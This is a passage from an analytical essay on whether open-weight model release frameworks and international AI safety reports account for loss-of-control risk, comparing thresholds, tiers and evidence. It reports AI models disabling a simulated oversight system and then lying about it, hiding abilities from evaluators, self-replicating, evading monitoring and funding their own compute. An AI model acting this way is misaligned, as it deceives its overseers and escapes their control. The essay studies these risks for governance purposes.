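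An assessment of GLM-5.2 would therefore have provided little information about how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they make a material change to a model's training data, post-training, design or tools. This addresses surprises in the developer's own work, but a well-resourced downloader could also do more post-training and might be just as surprised by the result.

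*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The delay gave the security partners a short head start over attackers.

Z.AI published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with its partners. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by permanently requiring organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI nevertheless saw Z.AI's delay as a sign of progress, and knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for postponing an open release.

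The case fits the yellow zone well. It also shows the framework's scope in practice, because Z.AI justified the delay by the model's possible misuse. The same post-training had made GLM-5.3 much better at long tasks, an ability that matters for loss of control, but Z.AI did not give this as its reason for waiting.

### Red lines for a risk outside the scope

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework deliberately does not cover loss of control, but its red zone could still require a developer to withhold a model because of that risk. A developer must suspend release when a model crosses any red line in Framework 2.0, and a footnote lists the areas that have such lines: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

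According to AI45Lab's overview, versions of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework before 2.0 covered both passive loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues set aside, and AI systems that actively undermine human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied version 1.0 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using red and yellow lines to judge models on risks including strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems.

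A model could be poor at biology and hacking, even after malicious fine-tuning, but keep copies of itself running when evaluators try to shut them down. A developer who used only the open-weight framework to list the risks of release would not list this risk, and so might release the model without testing for it. A developer who also used Framework 2.0 would probably run the test and, if the behavior crossed a red line for loss of control, would have to suspend the release.

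On the most charitable reading, the two frameworks differ in scope. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote theirs as a companion to Framework 2.0, so it makes sense for their list to cover only the risks that openness changes. The red lines apply to every model. A model that crosses a red line for loss of control is too dangerous to deploy normally even as a closed service, and its developer withholds the weights for that reason rather than because of any risk specific to openness.

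On this reading, open-weight models face a stricter limit than closed ones for misuse but the same limit for loss of control. Suppose the limit for misuse is 70 for closed models and 50 for open-weight ones, and the limit for autonomy is 80 for both. A developer could then release the weights of a model that scores 40 for misuse and 75 for autonomy. If open release made loss of control more likely, and assessors lowered the autonomy limit for open-weight models to 65, the developer would have to keep those weights private. In this example, whether a model that passes on misuse and scores between 65 and 80 for autonomy can be released openly depends on whether the evidence shows that open release adds to loss-of-control risk.

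This reading removes the contradiction but fits poorly with some of the framework's reasoning. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that open release widens every category of threat source, and they give misalignment as an example of a threat source. They also argue that open-weight models need a different safety margin because the developer loses control over deployment, and they make no exception for loss-of-control risk. A company that discovers after launch that its closed model resists being shut down can at least stop offering it. By the framework's logic, that seems to be a reason to set a lower autonomy limit for open-weight models.

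Concordia AI and Z.AI could reply that this is a reason to expect an effect, not evidence of one. For misuse, they can point to experiments in which researchers fine-tuned open-weight models for dangerous purposes, but they know of nothing comparable for loss of control. This applies the same standard to both risks, but they do not specify how much evidence would meet it. Researchers might produce such evidence before a release, for example by testing whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more likely to resist shutdown. If the evidence comes instead from an incident with a downloaded model, adding loss of control to the framework will affect only models not yet released.

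## How the international scientific reports treat the two subjects

Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. If such evidence exists, it ought to appear in the reports that large international groups of scientists write for governments. The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Each covers both open-weight models and loss of control, but mostly separately.

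### Two sections of the 2026 report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) discusses loss of control in its chapter on risks. It discusses open-weight models more than fifty pages later, in the chapter on risk management.

The section on loss of control is organised around the three conditions of capability, harmful tendency and opportunity. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities: acting on plans without help, deceiving people, working out what people believe and want, recognising its own situation (such as being under test), evading oversight, persuading people, and keeping copies of itself running. They report early signs of several of these in laboratories. For example, when researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. But the models usually failed in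 basic ways or were detected, and a real loss of control would require a model to combine several of these abilities over a long period.

Bengio and colleagues do not mention open weights in this section, even where they seem relevant. For example, they ask whether policymakers should set rules for what AI systems may access and do in different settings, including critical ones such as energy grids. A company that runs a closed model can help enforce such rules, but nobody has that role when people run a model on their own machines.

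In the section on open weights, Bengio and colleagues focus almost entirely on misuse. They write that open weights can worsen the malicious uses described earlier, from scams to biological attacks, because people can remove safeguards and work unobserved. The main gap they see in the evidence is whether technical measures against misuse work in practice. They mention loss of control once, in a cross-reference, when they note that companies building products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring systems.

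A bank that builds an agent on a model with this flaw has a problem whether it downloaded the model or rents it from a closed service. But once somebody finds the flaw, it is harder to correct for every user of an open-weight model. If 1,000 companies use the model through a closed service, the operator can correct it for all of them at once. If they downloaded it instead and 700 install the corrected version, the other 300 go on running the flawed one.

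Bengio and colleagues think people are also likely, though not guaranteed, to find the flaw sooner in an open-weight model, because more people can study it. If the developer of a closed model took a year to find the flaw, the 1,000 companies would run flawed agents for a total of 12,000 company-months. If outsiders found it in an open-weight model after one month, the companies would run flawed agents for 1,000 company-months in that month, and the 300 stragglers would add 3,300 over the next 11, for a first-year total of 4,300. Open release would keep the lower total for about three years, after which the stragglers would push it above the closed model's. So even the one link in the report does not clearly count against open release.

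### Earlier editions

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with 96 expert contributors, added open-weight models as a new topic since the interim version of May 2024. It covered them in a separate section at the end of the chapter on risks, under a heading about their impact on AI risks in general. Loss of control had its own section earlier in that chapter, among the malfunctions. By 2026 the discussion of open weights had moved to the chapter on risk management, between technical safeguards and societal resilience. The new position makes more sense if open weights are a problem of missing safeguards than if they affect every kind of risk.

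Two shorter updates in late 2025 again treated the subjects separately. The first, in October, dealt with capabilities and risks, including the difficulty of overseeing more advanced models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management, including open-weight models. Its passage on open weights is about misuse and does not mention loss of control. It reports that people had modified open-weight image generators so often that these had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers had also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other people could restore it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the reports added only one cross-reference linking the two subjects.

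The November update contains a finding that could have supported a stronger link between the two subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on other topics, which nobody had trained them to do. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and most people who do so will not test it for behaviour unrelated to their purpose. The finding appears in a passage about attacks on safeguards, a page before the passage on open weights. It is only suggestive, since giving bad advice is very different from evading human control. Companies that let customers fine-tune closed models face the same problem, but they can test the results and withdraw a model that behaves badly.

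### Why there is no release threshold

The 2026 report gives no level of capability above which developers should keep weights private, partly because its mandate is to summarise research for many governments without making specific policy recommendations. A release threshold depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits of open models, which the report treats as a matter for decision-makers. The report comes closest to a recommendation when it says that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what the models could do after malicious fine-tuning. This would require developers to run tests, but it does not specify which results are too high for release.

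Loss of control also presents a scientific obstacle. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory. They add that even if experts agreed on a threshold, different abilities might interact in ways that make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed it.

For example, evaluators might score models from 0 to 100 on long-term planning and on hiding from monitors, and fail any model that scores above 70 on either. A model that scores 90 for planning and 5 for hiding would fail, although its overseers would see almost everything it did. A model that scores 65 on both would pass, although it could carry out a fairly long plan partly unseen. The second model may well be more dangerous. Evaluators could avoid this problem by testing both abilities in a single task, but they would then have to decide which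 task resembles a real loss of control.

### Small risks that add up

The small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about could add up especially fast for loss of control, because a system would have to succeed at several things in a row.

In a simplified example, an agent can keep itself running without human help only if it obtains money, rents a server, copies itself there and avoids detection. It has the same chance of success at each step, and success at one step does not affect the others. Developers follow a rule that they may publish a model if it is no more than 10 percentage points better at any step than the best open-weight model already available.

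| Model | Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all four | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model today | 50% | 6% | – |
| First new release | 60% | 13% | 7 |
| Second | 70% | 24% | 11 |
| Third | 80% | 41% | 17 |
| Fourth | 90% | 66% | 25 |

Every release follows the rule, but together they raise the chance of completing all four steps from 6% to 66%. The fourth release adds more than three times as much to that chance as the first.

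A better rule would limit how much each release could add to the chance of completing the whole task, but only a limit on the total, such as 30%, would prevent the third model's eventual release. If each release could add up to 15 points, the third model would have to stay private at first. Another developer could then publish a model with a 75% chance at each step, which would raise the total by only 8 points, to 32%. The third model would then add only 9 points, so it could be released too.

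A limit on the total, like a baseline fixed at some past date, can block releases that change very little, and it requires somebody to keep count across companies and countries. The example also leaves out improvements in defence. If cloud companies became better at spotting agents that rent servers for themselves, the chance of success at that step could fall for every model in the table, including those already released. Assessors would therefore have to remeasure the total periodically, as well as measure the increase from each new model.

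### The Singapore Consensus

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the research they consider most urgent. The report followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. It leaves out policy research, so it contains no release threshold either.

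The summary for policymakers has seven headings, including one for open-weight models and one for loss of control. The stated concern under open-weight models is misuse. The priorities are to test what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning, filter its training data, find lasting ways to remove dangerous abilities, trace harmful models in circulation and help society withstand misuse.

The heading on loss of control also covers the oversight of automated AI development. Here Bengio and colleagues focus on activity inside AI companies, which increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. They ask for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine control, and ways for outside authorities to learn how companies use powerful models internally. This suggests a better reason than lack of evidence for treating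 loss of control separately from open-weight models. If the most dangerous systems are the newest ones, and companies use them internally before anyone else gets access, loss of control could begin well before a company has to decide whether to publish the weights.

But in the section on assessing loss of control, the contributors write that it could also start outside the companies, if people deliberately release highly agentic systems. "Release" here seems to mean setting an agent loose on the internet rather than publishing weights, though publishing a capable model's weights would let many more people do it. The contributors point to existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs, and report fears that some AI systems may become an "invasive species in cyberspace". They write that models with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's closed model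 Claude Mythos especially need continuous study, because such models could power fully autonomous agents of this kind.

In the report's discussion of cyber misuse, Bengio and colleagues expect Mythos-level hacking abilities to spread within months, in some cases through open-weight models with ineffective safeguards. Together, the two passages imply that open release could soon supply what an autonomous agent needs to operate outside anyone's control, though Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. It gained some support soon afterwards, when Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which the company compared to Mythos 5 in cyber defence.

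The Singapore Consensus also recognises that openness matters more for some models than for others. It states that some models might enable serious misuse if published, others might hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed, and others might pose major risks either way. Concordia AI and Z.AI in effect place loss of control in the last group, but the Singapore Consensus does not specify which models or risks belong there.

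### The UN panel's preliminary report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, before the panel's brief on the break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The panel's members describe their work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so they also do not say which weights developers should publish.

In a table comparing closed and open models, the panel rates a closed developer's ability to limit misuse as the highest of any type, though still insufficient, and an open-weight developer's as "almost none". The table also has a row for control, which here means how far outsiders can shape a model for themselves, not the control that people might lose over an AI agent. Open-weight models do better than closed ones on this measure.

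The producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it, which the panel counts as an advantage for countries with little AI industry of their own. A government can build public services on such a model without fearing that a foreign company will switch them off. But the producer's inability to revoke access can also make the other kind of loss of control harder to stop, because the producer cannot switch off an agent that starts acting against its operator's wishes. The operator may still be able to, so the most important question is whether the agent has spread beyond the operator's machines.

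In its passage on AI agents, the United Nations panel warns that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act. It considers current oversight inadequate, partly because models may hide their abilities and aims from evaluators. The passage does not distinguish between open and closed models. Elsewhere, when discussing how to track AI systems after release, the panel observes that producers cannot see how people use downloaded models. This matters for loss of control as well as misuse, because warning signs in an agent's behaviour help little if the person running it neither notices nor reports them.

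### Caution, or a gap between chapters

The separation could reflect caution. A research summary can report only existing findings, and hardly anyone has studied whether open release affects loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, so publishing their weights could not yet have made much difference. Speculation about the link might have made the report less useful to governments that disagree about open models.

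Or the authors may have divided the work into chapters and left out a question that belonged to neither. The 2026 report offers some support for this explanation. It covers risks with thin evidence, including the possible extinction of humanity. Both sections described above also list gaps in the evidence. The section on loss of control mentions the lack of detailed models of how it might happen, and the section on open weights mentions doubts about measures against misuse, but neither mentions the effect of open weights on loss of control. If the authors had considered that effect and found too little evidence, they would probably have listed it as a gap.

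The explanations could both be true, because researchers may have divided the subjects in the same way and left little to summarise. Either way, these reports only weakly support the view that open release makes no difference. Concordia AI describes the state of the evidence accurately, and its staff should know it well, since they helped write both the 2026 report and the Singapore Consensus. But a lack of evidence counts for much less when few people have looked for it.

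If the reports separate the two subjects out of caution, they will probably change only after researchers run new experiments. If the separation results from the division into chapters, the reports could start connecting the subjects now by assessing whether anyone could detect and stop each warning sign for loss of control in a downloaded model. The UN panel could do this in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

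## Analyses that count autonomy against open release

The international reports mostly discuss open weights and loss of control separately, but some researchers have long connected them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the earliest. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) asks whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. Bostrom considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and expected its short-term effects to be mostly good. He had doubts about openness once somebody is close to building AI far more capable than people.

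When developers share code and methods, whoever leads has only a small lead. If making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work, and nobody can start that work until the rest of the system exists, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can stop and do it. A developer only two months ahead would have to give up the lead, and a less careful rival might finish first. Sharing would also tend to bring advanced AI sooner, which would leave less time to work out how to make such a system act as its developers intend, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

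Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, which lets outsiders study up-to-date systems and contribute to safety, and makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise a very powerful technology. Faster progress would benefit people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before advanced AI could help them. This benefit matters less to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, because they have less reason to hurry. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed good to him whether one prioritises people alive today or weighs all generations equally.

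This argument does not set a threshold for release. The danger Bostrom describes comes from the leading developers' own systems at the end of a race, not from copies that other people have downloaded. Releasing a model could add to that danger by helping rivals catch up, even if the model could do almost nothing unaided, so a test of its autonomy would not reveal the problem. But publishing weights may tighten a race less than publishing research does, because weights give rivals a finished model but fairly little information about how to train a better one.

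### Self-proliferation as an unresolved flaw

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked the narrower question of which models developers should make available for download. Elizabeth Seger led the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The group accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and AI up to then, but expected this to change for some models in the near future because of "extreme risks" such as large-scale physical harm or the disruption of essential services.

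"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" divides the risks of open release into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. Malicious use covers influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The paper explains in some detail how published weights help with these. For example, anyone could switch off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Published weights can also expose other companies' models to attack. Researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

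An open model can cause harm without a malicious user if its developer releases it with a flaw it has not noticed or fixed. Other people build products on the model, and the flaw spreads with it. Seger and colleagues give as examples biased behaviour, weakness to manipulated prompts, and "autonomous self-proliferation abilities". A model with these last abilities could evade monitoring, gain money and computing power without anyone's consent, or copy its own weights elsewhere. Seger and colleagues call these abilities "more speculative" than help with weapons or hacking, but think they could contribute to extreme harm, particularly in a model built into critical infrastructure.

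Treating self-proliferation as a flaw suggests that a developer could repair it before release. A developer could plausibly remove a model's tendency to copy itself without being asked, but is much less likely to be able to remove the ability, because a model that can rent a server and install software for its user can probably do the same for itself. Removing the ability would also remove much of what people want from an agent. The category also affects what the developer does next, since developers usually fix a flaw and publish, but may decide not to publish a model that can help make a biological weapon.

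The paper nevertheless covers loss of control most fully in its discussion of flaws. Downloaders can use a model for tasks that nobody assessed, fine-tune it, or connect it to other software. Each of these changes can bring back a flaw that the developer had fixed, or create a new one. AutoGPT, an early example of connecting a model to other software, let GPT-4 pursue a goal through many steps by writing its own follow-up prompts. Users also have a reason to refuse safety updates, which often stop a model from doing something, whereas ordinary software updates make a program work better. If a new version of an agent asked for permission before every purchase, for instance, people who liked the old one's independence might keep the old version.

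Seger and colleagues also ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, using questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. These cover how easily each side could get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how quickly the fixes reach everyone. With ordinary software, the balance tends to favour defenders, since a patch usually solves the problem and often installs automatically. For capable AI models, the group tentatively expects attackers to gain more. The questions about attackers' knowledge have little bearing on a system that acts without instructions, but those about fixes apply fully, and the answers are as discouraging as they are for misuse.

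### How much of the conclusion rests on autonomy

Autonomy is also part of how the group defines the models that worry it. The group is mainly concerned with models at level 3 of the AI Safety Levels, a scale that Anthropic published in 2023. A model reaches that level if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse *or* shows "low level autonomous capabilities". A model that could work alone would therefore qualify even if it knew nothing useful about weapons.

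The recommendations do not reflect this. The table lists all five and what each would probably need to add if autonomy counted as much as misuse.

| Recommendation | Examples or reasons given | What counting autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that some models will be too risky to publish, at least initially | Help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, highly effective manipulation | Autonomous replication as a further reason to withhold a model |
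| Assess risks rigorously before release | People may remove safeguards or fine-tune the model for misuse | Fine-tuning the model for long unaided tasks, then testing it |
| Consider alternatives to publication | Staged release, access for researchers and auditors, public involvement in decisions | Checks on the computers that run the model as well as on the people who use it |
| Agree standards for releasing each component | Weights, code and data each make different activities possible | Standards for the software that turns a model into an agent |
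| Have governments oversee releases when the stakes are high | Companies may choose friendly assessors or ignore results | Rules on who is liable when nobody intended the harm |

The paper's conclusion rests almost entirely on misuse, although its definitions allow for a model being too dangerous because of its autonomy alone. The risks from weapons and cyberattacks are enough to justify all five recommendations, even without autonomy. Without misuse, the paper would be left with an ability it describes as speculative and a number of more ordinary flaws, which would support better testing and perhaps a delay, but hardly a refusal to publish the model.

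The word "speculative" is also out of date. In the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents did much of what Seger and colleagues meant by evading monitoring. The break-ins do not show that a model can keep itself supplied with money and computing power for long.

The group's discussion of whether openness speeds up progress bears on Bostrom's race. They separate new applications, safety research and gains in capability, and say openness helps most with applications. They expected nearly all capability gains to come from the leading companies, because training a new model already cost $10–100 million and, by a projection they cited, would cost $1–10 billion in the coming years. If so, publishing weights would do little to help outsiders overtake the leaders, but it might bring weaker competitors closer and so shorten the lead that Bostrom wanted a careful developer to have. The group would count faster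 capability gains as a benefit only if beneficial uses grew more than the risks.

They were also cautious about how much open release would help safety research. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour through a closed service, but they need much deeper access to try to change its aims or understand its internal workings. In 2023, however, methods for studying the inside of a model could not yet handle the largest models, and many academics lacked the computers to run them. The group therefore preferred to give vetted researchers special access to closed models. This works only if companies offer enough access and do not favour friendly researchers, so the group suggested that an independent body could decide who gets it.

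### The Carnegie paper

A year later, Seger and 17 co-authors with very different views on openness wrote *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) after a meeting in Italy organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The participants included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, as well as academics and campaigners. The paper lists seven points on which agreement seemed to be emerging and 17 questions that remained open.

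The document's introduction mentions warnings that open models increase the risk of people eventually losing control of AI. The signatories agree that publishing weights tends to amplify a model's good and bad effects, and the bad ones include AI systems "acting autonomously in ways unintended by their creators or users". This may be the clearest statement, in a document that employees of both open and closed developers signed, that open release can make loss of control worse. The signatories add that such tendencies are theoretical and may not hold for a particular model. For instance, a closed model loses much of its safety advantage if its developer does not monitor it.

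The paper's release rule is much more general. Under it, developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits and apply "precautionary friction", mostly staged release or limited access, to models with new and dangerous abilities. Bateman and colleagues list loss of control among the risks, but they do not name an ability that should trigger this friction. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should have kept private.

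Bateman and colleagues observe that some people in the wider debate worry most about harms that are already happening, such as intimate images made without consent, while others focus on larger but more speculative dangers, such as loss of control. Both groups can agree that developers should weigh risks and still disagree about how much each risk counts. The signatories also had little earlier work to draw on, since the paper calls autonomy and persuasion "quite undertheorized" in the risk thresholds that companies had published by then.

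One of its suggestions is to handle loss of control separately from decisions about releasing models. Major powers might agree on a few strong international rules aimed only at this risk, perhaps with controls built into computer chips to help enforce them. The rules would apply wherever a model ran, so they could in principle cover downloaded models. Nobody has shown that they would work for models small enough to run on ordinary machines.

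### Tiers that depend on proof of safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, go further than the Carnegie group on the release rule but say less about loss of control. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and propose to let access to a model depend on how well its developer can demonstrate that release is safe. Their proposal amounts to four levels:

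- Most models would remain open for anyone to download.
- Vetted researchers could download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank.
- Other users could work with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights.
- If no form of access were safe, the developer would not release the model at all.

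Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. They argue for common thresholds by comparing two companies. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. A few months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the comparison is stronger evidence of inconsistent practice than of danger from R1.

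Neither their release rule nor their list of risks includes loss of control. The closest they come is a warning that standard tests often miss the damage that well-meaning fine-tuning does to safety training. They call this "unintended misuse", but the term fits poorly if an agent then works around its supervisors, because nobody is misusing the model.

The levels would need some changes if autonomy counted. UK Biobank checks who a researcher is and how securely they will store the data. Checking that a researcher is trustworthy protects well against bioterrorism but poorly against an agent that acts on its own, since the agent's behaviour does not depend on its user's intentions. The security of the researcher's computer matters more, including whether the agent can reach the internet from it. The sandbox may therefore be a better second level than the vetted download if the main concern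 is autonomy.

The more important difference is where the burden of proof falls. Concordia AI and Z.AI would add loss of control to their framework only if evidence showed that openness makes it worse. Özcan and colleagues would allow release only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks, and they warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. There is little good evidence either way about loss of control, so Concordia AI and Z.AI's approach leaves the threshold unchanged. If Özcan and colleagues added loss of control to their list, the lack of evidence could block the release of every fairly autonomous model until someone found a way to show that it was safe.

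### Thresholds for autonomy itself

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, do put autonomy into the rule. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to help 16 companies that had promised in May 2024 to define the risks they would not accept. They cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons to job losses, and give thresholds for each. The model autonomy category has four:

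- The model carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that contribute to critical steps in improving AI models.
- It can copy itself, or move its own weights to another place.
- People could use its abilities to develop autonomous weapons for attack.
- It substantially speeds up research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields.

The weapons threshold concerns misuse, because someone has to want the weapon. The other three concern abilities that matter even if nobody intends harm. A separate category covers a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators, which would make every other test less reliable.

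Raman and colleagues write that crossing a threshold may call for stronger risk management rather than halting a release. But they also advise that some thresholds should not take safeguards into account, which makes this option less useful for open-weight models. In practice, a model that crossed the self-copying threshold would be one to keep private.

They add an extra safety margin for open release. If a model would become dangerous at the skill level of a human expert, for example, they suggest setting the limit about halfway to that level. The example concerns weapons knowledge, but they apply the same reasoning to autonomy in general terms. They write that self-replication can be the red line, but that the threshold should be "several levels" before it. Their table doesn't quite do this, because it lists self-replication itself as a threshold, though the other thresholds in the category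 may provide some early warning. A developer who followed the advice would still have to decide which earlier ability should stop a release, such as renting a server without help or running for a day without supervision.

They also explain how to treat uncertain test results. An evaluator can compare the threshold either with the average result or with the upper end of the range in which the true value probably lies. The difference can be large when tests are expensive and few. Take a limit of 30% on the share of attempts in which a model copies itself to a new machine:

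| Attempts | Successes | Measured rate | Likely range (95% confidence) | Result on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8–42% | Too uncertain to pass |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 15–26% | Pass |

The model passes on its average in both cases. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing when the range overlaps the threshold. Evaluators of autonomy may find this difficult to do, since each attempt at a long task can take days.

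The Berkeley group also thinks that nobody should justify an open release by comparing it with earlier open releases, a practice it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It would instead consider how autonomous the model is in absolute terms. NTIA had included weights already in circulation in its baseline for marginal risk, so the two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about a model that is only slightly more autonomous than those already available to download.

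They also hold, following earlier work on risk thresholds, that an assessor who examines fewer kinds of harm should set stricter limits. As a compromise, assessors who count only misuse could therefore lower their misuse limit to allow for the loss of control they have not examined, but this correction would be crude. If an assessor lowered the misuse limit from 70 to 50, a model that scored 55 for misuse but could barely act alone would fail, while a model that scored 30 for misuse and 90 for autonomy would still pass.

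These autonomy thresholds are the most explicit in the studies discussed here, but they are unfinished. To show how to make one precise, the group describes AI research that speeds up by "y%" and raises the likelihood of loss of control by "z%", but they do not fill in the numbers. The three cases they work through in detail are weapons, deception of evaluators and misinformation, not autonomy.

### No plan for downloaded models

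A threshold helps only if every capable developer respects it. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay posted in early 2025 on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues there is no realistic way to ensure this. In August 2024, its author asked several researchers about the danger of losing control of open models. Most were much more worried about systems inside the leading companies. They expected closed models to stay ahead, so companies would encounter dangerous behaviour first and the world would have time to react before open-weight models caught up.

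The essay lists four problems with this expectation: companies might not report what they find, researchers have not agreed on what a serious warning sign looks like, other companies might keep publishing weights after a warning, and governments have not committed to stopping them. Not all four things have to go well for the world to react in time. Companies must report the warning sign and researchers must agree on what it means, but after that it is enough either for all companies to stop voluntarily or for governments to make them. In a rough calculation that gives each of the four an independent 70% chance, the world would react in time in about 45% of cases, compared with 24% if all four were necessary. These odds are better than the essay's list suggests, but still too low to justify relying on warning time.

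Restricting open models by law would also be difficult. The rules would have to apply almost everywhere, because people could download a model from any country that still allowed it. Governments would have less than a year to agree on the rules if open-weight models stayed that close behind closed ones. Weights might also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, about a week after the company offered the model to selected researchers. Enforcement could require severe penalties and extensive surveillance. The author opposes regulating open models at present and asks for more research.

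The essay therefore counts loss of control against open release without proposing a release threshold. The author also writes that a single powerful open model would create roughly the same risk as publishing every model of that class, which weakens the case for a threshold on each new model. If so, the first model to reach a dangerous level of autonomy adds nearly all the risk, and the second developer could honestly report a low marginal risk. The claim is probably too strong, since more models mean more users, more varied behaviour and more chances for something to go wrong. But it does mean that a threshold matters most for the first developer to reach that level.

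*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that no developer can permanently align an open-weight model against misuse or loss of control.

### Replies in the comments

Some replies to the "no plan" essay accept the danger but dispute where it lies. A researcher who develops precautions for AI companies answered that working on precautions for careful companies does not mean expecting every company to be careful. The researcher also thought the world would be better off if the most powerful developers kept control of their systems, even if other people ran misaligned models without safeguards, because the controlled systems could help defend against the others. On this view, the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on how far it trails the most capable controlled models, which a fixed limit on autonomy does not take into account.

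Another commenter pointed out that a dangerous AI system needs computing power as well as weights, and open release does not supply computing power. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon and help correcting laboratory mistakes needs very little of it, so open weights matter a great deal for that kind of misuse, but less for dangers that need many copies working at once.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware to run the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 at about $4 an hour, or roughly $35,000 a year for one copy running continuously. At that price, ten thousand copies would cost about $350 million a year, which few criminals could pay. But an agent that earned or stole more than $4 an hour could pay to run itself and use any surplus to start another copy. The need for computing power therefore protects well against people with small budgets, but only while agents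 cannot support themselves.

One commenter argued that developers should not publish models that can carry out AI research on their own "in the wild", and that the clearest place to stop would be before a model can fully replicate itself and adapt to obstacles. A recognisable stopping point is useful because companies and governments that disagree about much else might still agree on it.

A commenter replied to this proposal that a model's abilities can grow after its release. Meta published the largest version of Llama 3 in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had made a set of 1,000 worked examples of reasoning that anyone could use to cheaply fine-tune such a model to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have done this when the weights came out, so no test at that time could have measured the result. The commenter wanted to base limits on how much computing power went into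 training a model and how accurately it predicts text, because both give some indication of what people might later get out of it. The critic answered that policymakers would never adopt a limit on text prediction, and that a limit on training compute would come too late for Llama 3.

The margin that Raman and colleagues recommend could partly account for models improving after release. They justify it mainly by uncertain measurements and unreliable safeguards, although they also expect cheaper computing and wider expertise to make fine-tuning easier. If the dangerous level of autonomy is 80 on some scale, and new methods add about 10 points a year to models that are already out, a model that people will use for three years should score no more than 50 when it is released. The number of years is the hardest to choose, because people can use downloaded weights indefinitely. The commenter who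 proposed stopping before full replication relied on a different margin, between a model that can keep copies of itself running and one that could take over from people, and thought it would be wide enough.

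## Loss of control as a reason to allow some releases

Publishing weights can also reduce the risk of loss of control, because researchers outside the leading companies can use them to study how models go wrong. An assessor who counts this benefit may accept a release that an assessor who considers only misuse would refuse. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes close to this position in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025).

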